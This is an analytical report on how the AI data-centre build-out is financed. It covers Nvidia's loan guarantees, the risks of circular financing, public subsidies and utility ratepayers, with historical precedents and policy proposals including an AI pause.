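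EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026) reports that Nvidia's guarantees for all its partners came to at most $118 billion by that date, and that it had paid nothing under them. Up to $105 billion of that, or 89%, relates to OpenAI. The Information's October figure of more than $170 billion is larger because it includes other kinds of support. Parekh breaks it down into $164.5 billion of guarantees and commitments, some of them promises to buy capacity, and $7 billion of investment in AI cloud companies. The Information described all of it as support for neoclouds, but if the total includes the Ohio guarantee, as seems likely, well over half is for OpenAI.

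In November Colette Kress said that Nvidia's Ohio guarantee applies only when financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way. Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026) reports that Nvidia owes nothing if a project stalls before then. Lenders therefore bear the risk of early failure, which is considerable when the developer has yet to finish a data centre.

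Kress was speaking as interim chief executive. Nvidia announced on 12 November that Jensen Huang had resigned with immediate effect and that she would replace him while remaining chief financial officer. International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026) reports that she intended to be selective about future support. Technopolis News cites earlier reports that she had resisted some of Huang's deals and had herself cut the Ohio guarantee. According to EconoTimes' account of her latest forecast, Huang had returned by 1 December, so her stricter policy may not last.

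A weakness of supplier finance for borrowers is that a neocloud's chance of getting a loan in 2027 may depend on who runs its main supplier. *Huang* (Dina, 2026) cites a report that Nvidia was in talks to back Firmus, a neocloud that had tried and failed to list its shares. Nvidia may have seen value that other investors missed, or it may have wanted to sell more chips.

### Circular financing

Critics object that Nvidia is paying for its own sales. Analysts at the bank UBS raised the question as soon as Nvidia announced the platforms, according to Axios' *Nvidia's plan for Wall Street could add fresh fuel*.

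Suppose Nvidia invests 10 in a lab, which spends the 10 on chips that cost Nvidia 2.5 to make. Nvidia reports revenue of 10 and a profit of 7.5, and it owns shares that it values at 10. If the lab later fails, Nvidia writes off the shares, and its loss over the whole period is only 2.5, the cost of the chips. But by then Nvidia has reported growing sales and high profits, and other investors may have built factories and data centres because of those results.

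Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, makes a similar criticism of cloud companies that invest in AI labs. An investor that also sells computing to a start-up lacks an ordinary investor's incentive to keep the start-up's computing bill low. Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic, which then bought Amazon's chips and cloud services. By February 2026 Amazon valued its stake at $60.6 billion, partly using its own estimates because Anthropic's shares have no public price.

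Grogan makes a good point about incentives, but also wrote in March that the circular structure was collapsing. Anthropic's results since then suggest otherwise. By August its revenue was running at $65 billion a year, eight times Amazon's total investment in the company, and that much money has to come mainly from customers. OpenAI is a harder case because it still relies on new funding rounds to pay for its commitments.

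Nvidia replies that its platforms use other people's money and that OpenAI will pay the lease in Ohio. This answers only the charge that Nvidia's own money is coming back to it, since money from an insurance company isn't Nvidia's. But a guarantee gives the lender less reason to be careful. Suppose a fund lends 80 against a project that cost 100. If the project fails and the equipment sells for 60, the fund loses 20. With a guarantee of up to 25 from Nvidia, it loses nothing unless the equipment sells for less than 55. SiliconANGLE adds that even with independent capital, many projects may still rely on the same few labs for demand.

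Nvidia's direct investment probably explains only a small part of its sales so far. If its $7 billion in AI cloud companies provided all the equity in projects financed with 80% debt, it would support $35 billion of total spending. Nvidia sold more than that to customers other than the hyperscalers in a single quarter. Its stakes in the labs are larger, and its shareholdings total nearly $100 billion, though much of that is probably gains in value rather than money it invested. Guarantees could matter more from 2028, when the Ohio campus begins to open.

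### When supplier and customer fail together

A more serious problem is that Nvidia would have to pay when it could least afford to. Its guarantees fall due if customers stop paying, which is most likely when demand for AI disappoints, and weak demand would also hurt Nvidia's sales.

Around 2000, Lucent, then the largest American maker of telephone equipment, had promised about $8 billion in loans and guarantees to its customers, many of them new telephone companies with little revenue. One customer, Winstar, borrowed from Lucent to buy Lucent's equipment. When the telecoms boom ended, customers defaulted and stopped ordering at the same time. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001, and Lucent's revenue fell from about $34 billion in its 2000 financial year to about $12 billion in 2002. American courts later found that Lucent had pressed Winstar to buy equipment before Winstar needed it, so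 that Lucent could report higher sales.

Lucent's promises came to about 24% of a year's revenue. Nvidia's guarantees come to 28% of the revenue it expects this year, so it is no safer on that measure. But Nvidia is far more profitable than Lucent ever was. It reported net income of $59.7 billion for its second quarter and $65.3 billion for its third, which together exceed the most it could have to pay under the guarantees. It also spent $28.1 billion on dividends and share buybacks in the third quarter, and it could keep that money in a crisis.

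Any test of whether Nvidia could pay its $118 billion of guarantees has to assume that its profits have shrunk. If they fell by four-fifths, to about $13 billion a quarter, paying the full amount would take just over two years' profit. Nvidia could probably manage that, because the guarantees begin in stages from 2028 and cover payments spread over many years. Its $390 billion of purchase commitments are a greater danger, because in a slump it would have to pay for parts it no longer needed.

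Residual values can also fall everywhere at once. IBM's mainframe computers were popular with leasing companies until 1986, when Congress abolished a tax credit that had favoured leasing. Cheaper systems based on microprocessors were arriving at the same time and, according to SiliconANGLE, the resale value of mainframes collapsed. Having many customers did not protect a leasing company from this loss if they had all leased the same machine.

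Supplier finance can work for decades when a supplier has many customers whose financial troubles are unrelated. Axios compares Nvidia's platforms with GMAC, the General Motors lending arm that financed car buyers. One family's default on a car loan has little to do with whether other families default. By contrast, 89% of Nvidia's guarantees are tied to one lab.

### Closing the market to rivals

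Finance can also protect a supplier's market share. In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission reported on the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. The cloud companies received a share of the labs' equity or revenue and some rights to be consulted or to exclude others. The labs agreed to spend much of the money invested in them on their partners' cloud services. The staff warned that such terms could make it costly for a lab to change supplier, limit other developers' access to computing and give the cloud companies confidential information about technology and business plans. They did not conclude that any of the deals broke the law.

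Nvidia's agreement in Ohio raises the same concern about chips. For 20 years, rival chip makers won't be able to sell processors for the first 4.25 GW of the campus, even if theirs are better or cheaper. CJ Muse, an analyst at Cantor Fitzgerald, told Axios that Nvidia sees the financing platforms as "another competitive moat". A new chip maker might have to guarantee its customers' debts as well as design a good chip, and few start-ups could do both.

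However, Nvidia's support helps neoclouds compete with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which can borrow far more cheaply. Rival suppliers with strong finances can also match it, as Broadcom and Google did for Anthropic. Shares in Broadcom, Alphabet and Amazon all fell when the platforms were announced, perhaps because investors expected less competition in chips and more in cloud services.

The ban on rival chips deserves more suspicion than the guarantee. The guarantee may help finance a campus that lenders would otherwise avoid, whereas the ban adds no capacity and makes the site harder to let if OpenAI leaves. But the ban also raises Nvidia's profit from the deal, so without it Nvidia might have offered a smaller guarantee or none. A shorter ban, perhaps for one generation of chips, would still have given Nvidia over $100 billion of expected gross profit and left later generations open to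 competition.

### Leverage that no single balance sheet shows

Supplier support can make a borrower look safer than it is. Parekh explains that Nvidia's investments help neoclouds cover the part of a project's cost that lenders won't finance. Lenders treat that part as a cushion against losses, and they assume whoever provides it has studied the project carefully because that investor would lose money first.

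Suppose the fund had lent 80 against a project costing 100, and Nvidia had provided half of the remaining 20 as equity. If the equipment then sold for 60, the owners, including Nvidia, would lose their 20, and Nvidia would pay the fund another 20 under its guarantee. Nvidia would bear 30 of the total loss of 40, although the neocloud's accounts might show only a well-capitalised company with an ordinary loan. To find out how much of the industry's debt depended on Nvidia, an investor would have to combine the accounts of neoclouds, special purpose vehicles and Nvidia itself.

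Selling the loans on would make this harder still. Axios expects much of the $500 billion to come from securitisation, which would spread the loans among insurers, pension funds and state investment funds. SiliconANGLE notes that nobody has announced such sales and that the platforms would begin with loans to individual projects. But once the loans are spread out, an insurer in one country and a pension fund in another might both depend on Nvidia's guarantee without knowing it.

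SiliconANGLE also estimates how the platforms would change the risk of a crash. It puts the chance that a broad downturn begins in 2027 at 10% without them and 5% with them, but the chance for 2030 rises from 20% to 30%. The sum of its figures for 2027 to 2030 falls only from 90% to 85%. These are one outlet's guesses, and the 90% seems far too confident. A shift toward a later downturn is plausible, though, because easier finance would keep weak projects going for longer and bring more capacity into use before customers have shown what they will pay for it.

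## Financing by governments and by electricity customers

Nvidia's guarantee for OpenAI's campus in Ohio can reach $105 billion. Very few other companies could promise that much, but a national government could. It can also borrow more cheaply than a technology company, and it won't go bankrupt if demand for AI is lower than expected. The public can end up financing the build-out through taxes and through electricity bills that help pay for new power plants and lines.

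### Six kinds of public support

| Instrument | What the public provides | When it loses money |
|---|---|---|
| Loan guarantee | A promise to repay lenders | The borrower defaults |
| Tax credit or exemption | Revenue it would otherwise collect | The project would have gone ahead anyway |
| Purchase commitment | Payment for computing time | The time is worth less than the agreed price |
| Public ownership | The whole cost | The capacity is worth less than it cost |
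| Sovereign fund | Shares in a company or project | The shares fall in value |
| Development bank | Loans or purchases on easy terms | The borrower defaults, or the terms were too generous |

In February 2026 the Department of Energy made the largest American guarantee so far, backing $26.5 billion of loans to Georgia Power and Alabama Power, subsidiaries of the Southern Company, for power plants and power lines. The Treasury provides the money, as Latitude Media explains, so taxpayers bear the loss if the utilities default. The loans should eventually save the company more than $300 million a year in interest, according to Power Magazine's *World’s Largest Energy Lender Steers Federal Financing Toward Baseload, Transmission, and Nuclear*. On the full $26.5 billion, that is equivalent to an interest rate about 1.1 percentage points lower.

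Tax exemptions are much more common. Forty American states subsidise data centres, mostly by not charging sales tax on their equipment, according to CBPP's *States Began Scaling Back Expensive Subsidies for Data Centers* (2026). Virginia's exemption runs until 2035. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that data centre operators there invested $48.6 billion in the 2025 financial year, including $33.2 billion in untaxed equipment and software. Bloomberg Tax puts the lost revenue at $1.6 billion, about 16 times the state's early projections.

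The European Union chose a purchase commitment for its AI gigafactories, up to seven large computing sites. DW (2026) reports that €10 billion of the plan's roughly €30 billion would come from the EU and member states and €20 billion from private investors. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), private partners pay to build a site, and public bodies promise in advance to buy some of its computing time once it is running. The EU's share can't exceed 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and member states must at least match it. A consortium that installs €3 billion of equipment could therefore count on about €1 billion of public purchases. The public pays nothing if the site never opens, and the private partners bear most of the loss if it opens but attracts few other customers.

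Only €1 billion of the EU's own money is firm so far, and another €4 billion depends on a budget that governments have not yet adopted. The plan is also modest by American standards. It requires at least 75,000 advanced chips at each of four sites and 100,000 at each of the other three, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). At 72 chips to a 100-kilowatt rack, those 600,000 chips would draw about 0.8 GW, less than the 1.2 GW campus at Abilene. EuroHPC JU, the EU's supercomputing body, expects sites to start operating within 18 months of their selection in early 2027, according to its *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). In November the organisers moved one of two bidding deadlines to February 2027 because member states needed more time to approve their contributions, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call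 for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). The first sites are therefore unlikely to open before late 2028.

EuroHPC has also deployed 12 publicly owned supercomputers, including JUPITER in Germany. Researchers, companies and public bodies can apply to use them. China directs construction on a far larger scale. An opinion essay in Palladium (2026) puts the country's plan for national AI data centres at $295 billion over five years. An earlier Chinese programme shows the risk of building capacity that goes unused. Under that programme, provinces and companies announced more than 500 data centre projects but had completed only 150 by the end of 2024, and Chinese publications reported that about 80% of the new capacity was idle. Data centre operators in Zhengzhou gave away computing vouchers to attract users.

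Sovereign funds invest a state's savings, so its citizens bear the losses even if the data centres are abroad. MGX is one of the most active. Abu Dhabi's sovereign fund Mubadala set it up to invest in AI, according to Bloomberg's *BlackRock’s GIP Buys Aligned Data Centers in $40 Billion Bet* (2025). In July 2026 MGX and its partners bought the American developer Aligned Data Centers at a valuation of about $40 billion, according to Invest with Abu Dhabi's *MGX, AIP and BlackRock's GIP complete acquisition of Aligned Data Centers* (2026). Most of that value was in Aligned's existing campuses and contracts. The buyers also committed $5 billion to expansion, according to Middle East AI News' *MGX-led consortium completes $40 billion Aligned buyout*. If debt covered the other 80% of the cost, that would pay for about 1.9 GW of buildings and power connections, but not for the chips.

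Even Gulf states can run short of money. Humain, a company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign fund, plans 1.9 GW by 2030, which would cost about $100 billion fully equipped. Fortune (2026) reports that Humain is turning to outside investors as the kingdom restrains its spending. The country's National Infrastructure Fund has offered Humain up to $1.2 billion towards 250 MW, about 9% of the full cost of that capacity. Arab News' *PIF-backed Humain secures up to $1.2bn to expand AI infrastructure* (2026) describes the framework for this funding as non-binding. The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026) reports that a public development bank, Banco Português de Fomento, is leading Portugal's gigafactory bid, with up to €200 million for computing time and the same again from EuroHPC.

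### The dispute over a backstop for OpenAI

On 27 October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to help extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to cover AI data centres, servers and grid equipment, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025). It also proposed grants, loans and loan guarantees, including for suppliers of copper, electrical steel and other materials. OpenAI said direct funding could cut the wait for transformers and similar parts "from years to months", SiliconANGLE (2025) reported.

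Nine days later Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told a conference that the government could "backstop the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". Tangermann writes in *Trump Admin Says It's Not Bailing Out the AI Industry* that she withdrew the remark almost at once and said OpenAI was not seeking a backstop. Sam Altman, the chief executive, added in a post reproduced by Tom's Hardware (2025) that "we do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters". President Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, ruled out a federal bailout and said that if one company failed, others would take its place. Officials then told Bloomberg that they had no plans for a backstop (*Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar*, 2025).

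Altman's denial covered guarantees for OpenAI's own data centres, and did not withdraw the request for tax credits. Most of the public argument was about the guarantee, although the tax credits could have cost far more. A 35% credit on the whole $53 billion cost of a fully equipped gigawatt would be worth $18.6 billion, and the government would pay it even if the project succeeded. If the government instead guaranteed $42 billion of debt on the same gigawatt, with a 10% chance of default and lenders recovering half their money, the expected cost would be $2.1 billion.

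Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to both. In a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published on 18 November, she noted that OpenAI had lost $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025. She suspected that OpenAI was tying itself so closely to the government and the economy that a rescue would become unavoidable. The White House did not answer the letter, according to *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (2026), her office's release about a second letter, sent to Altman.

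Sacks had said he wanted easier permits and more power generation without higher household electricity rates, according to Stocktwits' *No Federal Bailout for AI, Says David Sacks* (2025). Federal lending in 2026 largely matched those aims. After the loans to Southern, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Closes Loan to AEP Texas* (2026) announced up to $3.26 billion for the Texas grid in July. In October, the department completed a $5.1 billion package for the utility Alliant. Nvidia, rather than the government, gave OpenAI the kind of guarantee Friar had described.

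### How much investment the support adds

Public support achieves nothing if the investment would have happened without it. Additionality is the extent to which support causes extra investment, and the best estimate for data centres comes from Georgia. A 2022 state study assumed that 90% of data centre construction there depended on a sales tax exemption. *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (Justice and Shepherd, 2025) used much better data, including tax records for 34 data centres and a list of sites across the country, and estimated the share at 30% using a statistical model.

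Georgia gave up $474 million of revenue in the 2025 financial year and recovered about $42 million from the extra economic activity, according to the Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025). Justice and Shepherd nevertheless calculate that each dollar of lost revenue adds $2.86 to the state's economy between 2018 and 2030, compared with $1.32 if the state spent it on public services. But the $2.86 includes the wages of builders, many of whom could have found other work.

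The exemption probably added much less to national capacity than to Georgia's. If 30% of the state's construction depends on the exemption, Georgia has 43% more construction than it would have without it. Ending such exemptions would raise costs by about 7%, according to TechRadar's *A torrent of states are repealing data center tax exemptions* (2026). A 7% saving could hardly increase national construction by 43%, but it could easily persuade a developer to choose Georgia over Tennessee. States that compete this way lose revenue and together add little capacity.

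The Southern loans have a similar weakness. A former official told Latitude Media that such loans mainly reduce a utility's interest costs across the whole company, "so it doesn't really matter what it funds". Southern already planned to spend $81 billion between 2025 and 2029. Its customers benefit from cheaper borrowing, but the loans don't necessarily lead to more power plants.

Each argument for public money needs its own evidence that the money would achieve something that wouldn't have happened otherwise. Spillovers, the benefits that AI brings to people who pay nothing for it, justify a subsidy only if it increases the uses that produce them. A subsidy for all computing also pays for advertising systems that companies would have built anyway. Coordination is a good reason for a guarantee when the developers of a power plant and a data centre are each waiting for the other, but the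 government has to show that they couldn't have solved the problem with a contract. The government's planned $17.5 billion of loans for parts for ten nuclear reactors may meet this test, because factories need firm orders before they expand and utilities want to know that parts will be available before they commit. For each pair of reactors, the manufacturer Westinghouse and its partner must first put in $500 million each.

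The national security argument concerns who controls capacity as well as how much there is. A government might reasonably pay to have a data centre at home even if this adds nothing to the world's total, but it should check that it gets the control it is paying for. Open Future points out that the EU's tender lets global cloud companies serve as anchor customers of the gigafactories, and that some of their services may be exempt from the sovereignty conditions. European public money could therefore help build capacity for the American companies on which Europe wants to depend less.

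The case for giving researchers and small firms access to computing is easier to test, because one can check whether a university got computing time it couldn't otherwise afford. The government can buy time on existing machines, so this doesn't require a new data centre. While capacity is short, that time comes from other customers, so the government has to believe that the university will make better use of it.

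### What a subsidy does when supply is slow

Economists measure how strongly supply responds to price by its elasticity, *s*, the percentage rise in quantity when the price rises by 1%. Let *d* be the percentage fall in the quantity buyers want when the price rises by 1%. A subsidy of *σ* per cent creates a gap between what suppliers receive and what buyers pay. If the suppliers' price rises by *x* per cent, the buyers' price falls by *σ* − *x*. Supply and demand have to grow by the same amount, so *sx* = *d*(*σ* − *x*). The price suppliers receive therefore rises by *σd*/(*s* + *d*) per cent, and quantity rises by about

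*σ* × *sd*/(*s* + *d*)

Faster permits and more grid connections let suppliers deliver more at any given price. If they could deliver *a* per cent more, total quantity would rise by only *a* × *d*/(*s* + *d*) per cent, because the price would fall and suppliers would then offer less. The table sets *d* at 1.

| Policy and effect | Slow supply (*s* = 0.2) | Responsive supply (*s* = 2) |
|---|---|---|
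| 10% subsidy: extra capacity | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| 10% subsidy: rise in suppliers' price | 8.3% | 3.3% |
| Suppliers can deliver 10% more at any price: extra capacity | 8.3% | 3.3% |

When supply is slow to expand, five-sixths of the subsidy goes to suppliers through higher prices. Memory supply was slow to expand in early 2026, when Micron's prices rose by about 60% in a quarter and its shipments by only a few per cent, a supply elasticity of less than 0.1. A subsidy for data centres that year would have gone largely to memory makers, two of them in South Korea.

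Cheap loans have an even smaller effect than a 10% subsidy. Cutting the required return from 12% to 11% lowers the revenue needed per fully equipped megawatt by about 3%. This would increase capacity by 0.5% if supply is slow to respond, and by only 2% even if supply is responsive.

The government also has to raise the money. When supply responds slowly, it spends about $6 for each extra dollar's worth of capacity. Much of that is a transfer, but if raising a dollar in tax costs the economy another 20 cents because people work or invest less, raising $6 costs $1.20 in lost output. When supply is responsive, the government spends about $1.50 per extra dollar of capacity, and the loss is 30 cents. Both losses exceed the 17 cents of benefit that the investor wouldn't capture from that extra dollar of capacity if Zhang and colleagues' estimate for better models also applied to data centres. To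 justify a general subsidy, spillovers would have to be larger than anyone has measured.

Permits and grid investment look better by this reasoning, though delivering 10% more still costs money. Latitude Media reports that the AEP loan pays for nearly 100 transmission projects that could help connect 41 GW of new demand by 2030, largely from data centres. Even if only a tenth of that demand materialises, the loan comes to $0.8 billion per gigawatt, which the utility has to repay, compared with $5.3 billion for a 10% subsidy on a fully equipped gigawatt.

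Some physical limits would remain. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a study by the state legislature's audit commission, JLARC, found that meeting all the expected demand would be very difficult even without the state's clean energy law. Virginia would have to add solar power at twice its 2024 rate and build new gas plants, wind farms and power lines. Money for transformer factories could help from 2028, so OpenAI's request for aid to grid suppliers is easier to defend than a tax credit for data centres.

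### How electricity customers become financiers

A regulated utility borrows to build a power plant or power line, and a state commission then lets it charge customers enough to recover the cost and earn a return. Customers don't choose the investment and can't sell their share of it, but they bear much of the risk.

Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1,000 million a year and sells 50 terawatt-hours, so each megawatt-hour carries $20 of fixed costs. A new 1 GW data centre uses 8.76 terawatt-hours a year. If the grid has room, the fixed cost per megawatt-hour falls to $17, and everyone's bills fall. But if the utility builds a $2 billion plant for the data centre, recovers the cost evenly over 30 years and earns 8% on the unrecovered balance, it has to collect another $227 million in the first year. The fixed cost per megawatt-hour then rises to about $20.90. If the data centre closes after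 five years and nobody else needs the plant, the remaining customers pay $24 in fixed costs per megawatt-hour.

Growth in electricity demand has been linked to both smaller price rises and higher costs for customers. Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found in 2025 that American states with faster growth in demand had tended to have smaller price rises since 2019. Their data end in 2024, when many grids still had some spare capacity. PJM's independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the cost of the $14.7 billion auction to data centres, including some not yet built. Customers were therefore already paying for demand that might not arrive. In Virginia, JLARC found that data centres were covering their share of costs in 2024, but that their growth could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040, before inflation.

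The range is wide because nobody knows how much power data centres will need. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid cite projections that data centres will use between 6.7% and 12% of American electricity by 2028, compared with 4.4% in 2023. Utilities have to make decisions about power plants now, despite this uncertainty. Georgia Power has said that it may need up to 10 GW of new generation, about 80% of it for data centres.

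Regulators have frozen rates through 2027 in Alabama and through 2028 in Georgia. The freezes protect households until then, but if the utility can recover its costs later, households may get a larger bill in 2029. The federal loans to Southern reduce that bill by moving some of the risk to taxpayers, many of whom live in other states.

### Making large users commit

Early in 2026, President Trump wrote that technology companies building data centres must "pay their own way", as News From The States reports. Utilities and regulators have several ways to make them do so.

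| Place | What a large new user must pay | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | A study fee of at least $100,000 | Nearly all the cost of lines and plants if it leaves |
| Ohio (AEP) | At least 85% of the grid capacity it requested, for up to 12 years | Power plants, which AEP Ohio doesn't own |
| Virginia (Dominion), from 2027 | At least 85% of contracted grid capacity and 60% of generating capacity, for 14 years | 40% of generation, and costs after year 14 |

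An upfront fee is simple and discourages speculative requests, but it covers only a tiny share of a plant's cost. Minimum payments cover much more. They also show which developers are serious, since a company that requests 500 MW has to pay for most of it even if it uses only 100 MW. After Ohio's regulator approved minimum payments in 2025, requests to AEP Ohio fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW, so the utility no longer had to plan for about 17 GW that developers would not commit to.

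Even long contracts end well before power plants wear out. After 14 years, the utility in the example still has to recover $1.07 billion of its $2 billion. An exit fee equal to that balance would cover the shortfall if the customer can pay it. A special purpose vehicle with no other assets may not be able to, so the utility needs collateral or a parent company's promise to pay.

Such terms shouldn't stop a sound project. A 1 GW data centre has to earn about $13.5 billion a year, and paying the whole first-year cost of the plant would add 1.7% to that. A developer that refuses them probably has no customer yet or expects to leave early. But smaller firms may find it harder to post the collateral, so strict terms favour hyperscalers.

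### Private gains and public losses

Warren's main objection was that taxpayers would bear the losses while executives and shareholders kept the profits, which is what happens when a guarantee is free. The simplest solution is to charge for it. In the earlier example the guarantee would cost the government $2.1 billion on average, so it could ask for at least that much in fees or shares. Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares when it guaranteed payments at Lake Mariner, and the US government made over $300 million from similar rights after it guaranteed Chrysler's loans in 1980. But a fair fee also removes most of the subsidy, so a company that wants the guarantee only when it is free mainly wants the transfer from taxpayers.

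Governments can also share the gains through non-financial conditions. Social Europe argues that developers should contribute to grid costs and open publicly funded computing to universities and small firms. It also argues that jobs are a weak reason for support, because a planned data centre near Rostock in Germany would cost up to €5.6 billion and permanently employ about 120 people, or up to about €47 million per job.

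Refusing to give a guarantee may not protect taxpayers if lenders expect a rescue anyway. Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won’t need a government bailout*, argues that no technology company is too big to fail. He is probably right about the labs, since a rival could take over OpenAI's data centres and most of its customers. The banks and insurers that lend to the industry are a greater worry. If many of them failed together, a government might rescue them even if it had promised nothing to AI companies. Limits on how much each lender can put into data centres would guard against this, but they would also make capital scarcer.

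### Favoured firms

Altman himself wrote that governments should not pick winners and losers. The Energy Department's recent record gives some reason to worry that its loans depend on who wins elections, and builders can't rely on such loans when they plan. After the 2024 election, Southern asked the department to put its loan "on ice" because it didn't want the deal associated with the outgoing administration, according to the former official. Southern's first application, for about $20 billion, included solar projects. The final one dropped them and added 5 GW of gas. The department also cancelled a guarantee of nearly $5 billion for Grain Belt Express, a power line that would have carried 5 GW from Kansas to more populated parts of the Midwest.

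Open tenders with published criteria, such as the EU's, reduce favouritism. Large companies still have an advantage, because each gigafactory needs an investment of at least €4 billion to €5 billion, most of which the private partners have to provide. Palladium suggests that governments could instead help develop standard contracts and credit ratings for computing capacity, so that pension funds could lend without negotiating every deal from scratch. This would cost very little and wouldn't favour any particular company. It also fits the evidence that lenders are cautious because information about individual sites is hidden from them.

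### Those who want less capacity

Some people oppose faster building itself, regardless of who pays. In March 2023 an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4. In October 2025 a statement from the same group called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would outperform people at nearly everything, until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public supported it. The next month, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty that would prohibit the largest training runs and put all sizeable groups of AI chips in monitored facilities. In December Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on new AI data centres.

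Supporters of a pause see the shortage of power and chips as a useful delay, so they would prefer the less effective policy, choosing the subsidy, which adds 1.7%, over the grid reform, which adds 8.3%. The disagreement is mostly about the size of the risk. If each extra gigawatt adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $30 trillion loss, the expected harm is $30 billion, and hardly any data centre near break-even is worth building. If it adds a one-in-a-million chance, the expected harm is $30 million, which is negligible compared with a cost of $53 billion.

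Opponents of a pause reply that most computing serves ordinary users, and that if one country stops building, others won't. The first point is a reason to limit training rather than data centres, although the same chips can often both train models and serve users. The second is why the draft treaty is international. Public money might help enforce limits, because a government that pays for capacity can require its operator to report large training runs and give safety researchers access.

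Guaranteeing data centre debt could make governments more reluctant to restrict AI for safety reasons. If a government had guaranteed $100 billion of this debt and later paused AI training, borrowers would lose revenue, some would default, and taxpayers would cover the losses. The government could exclude losses caused by regulation from the guarantee, but lenders would charge more for that risk or refuse to take it. A commitment to buy computing time creates less of a conflict, because the government could stop using the time for training and give it to hospitals or universities instead.
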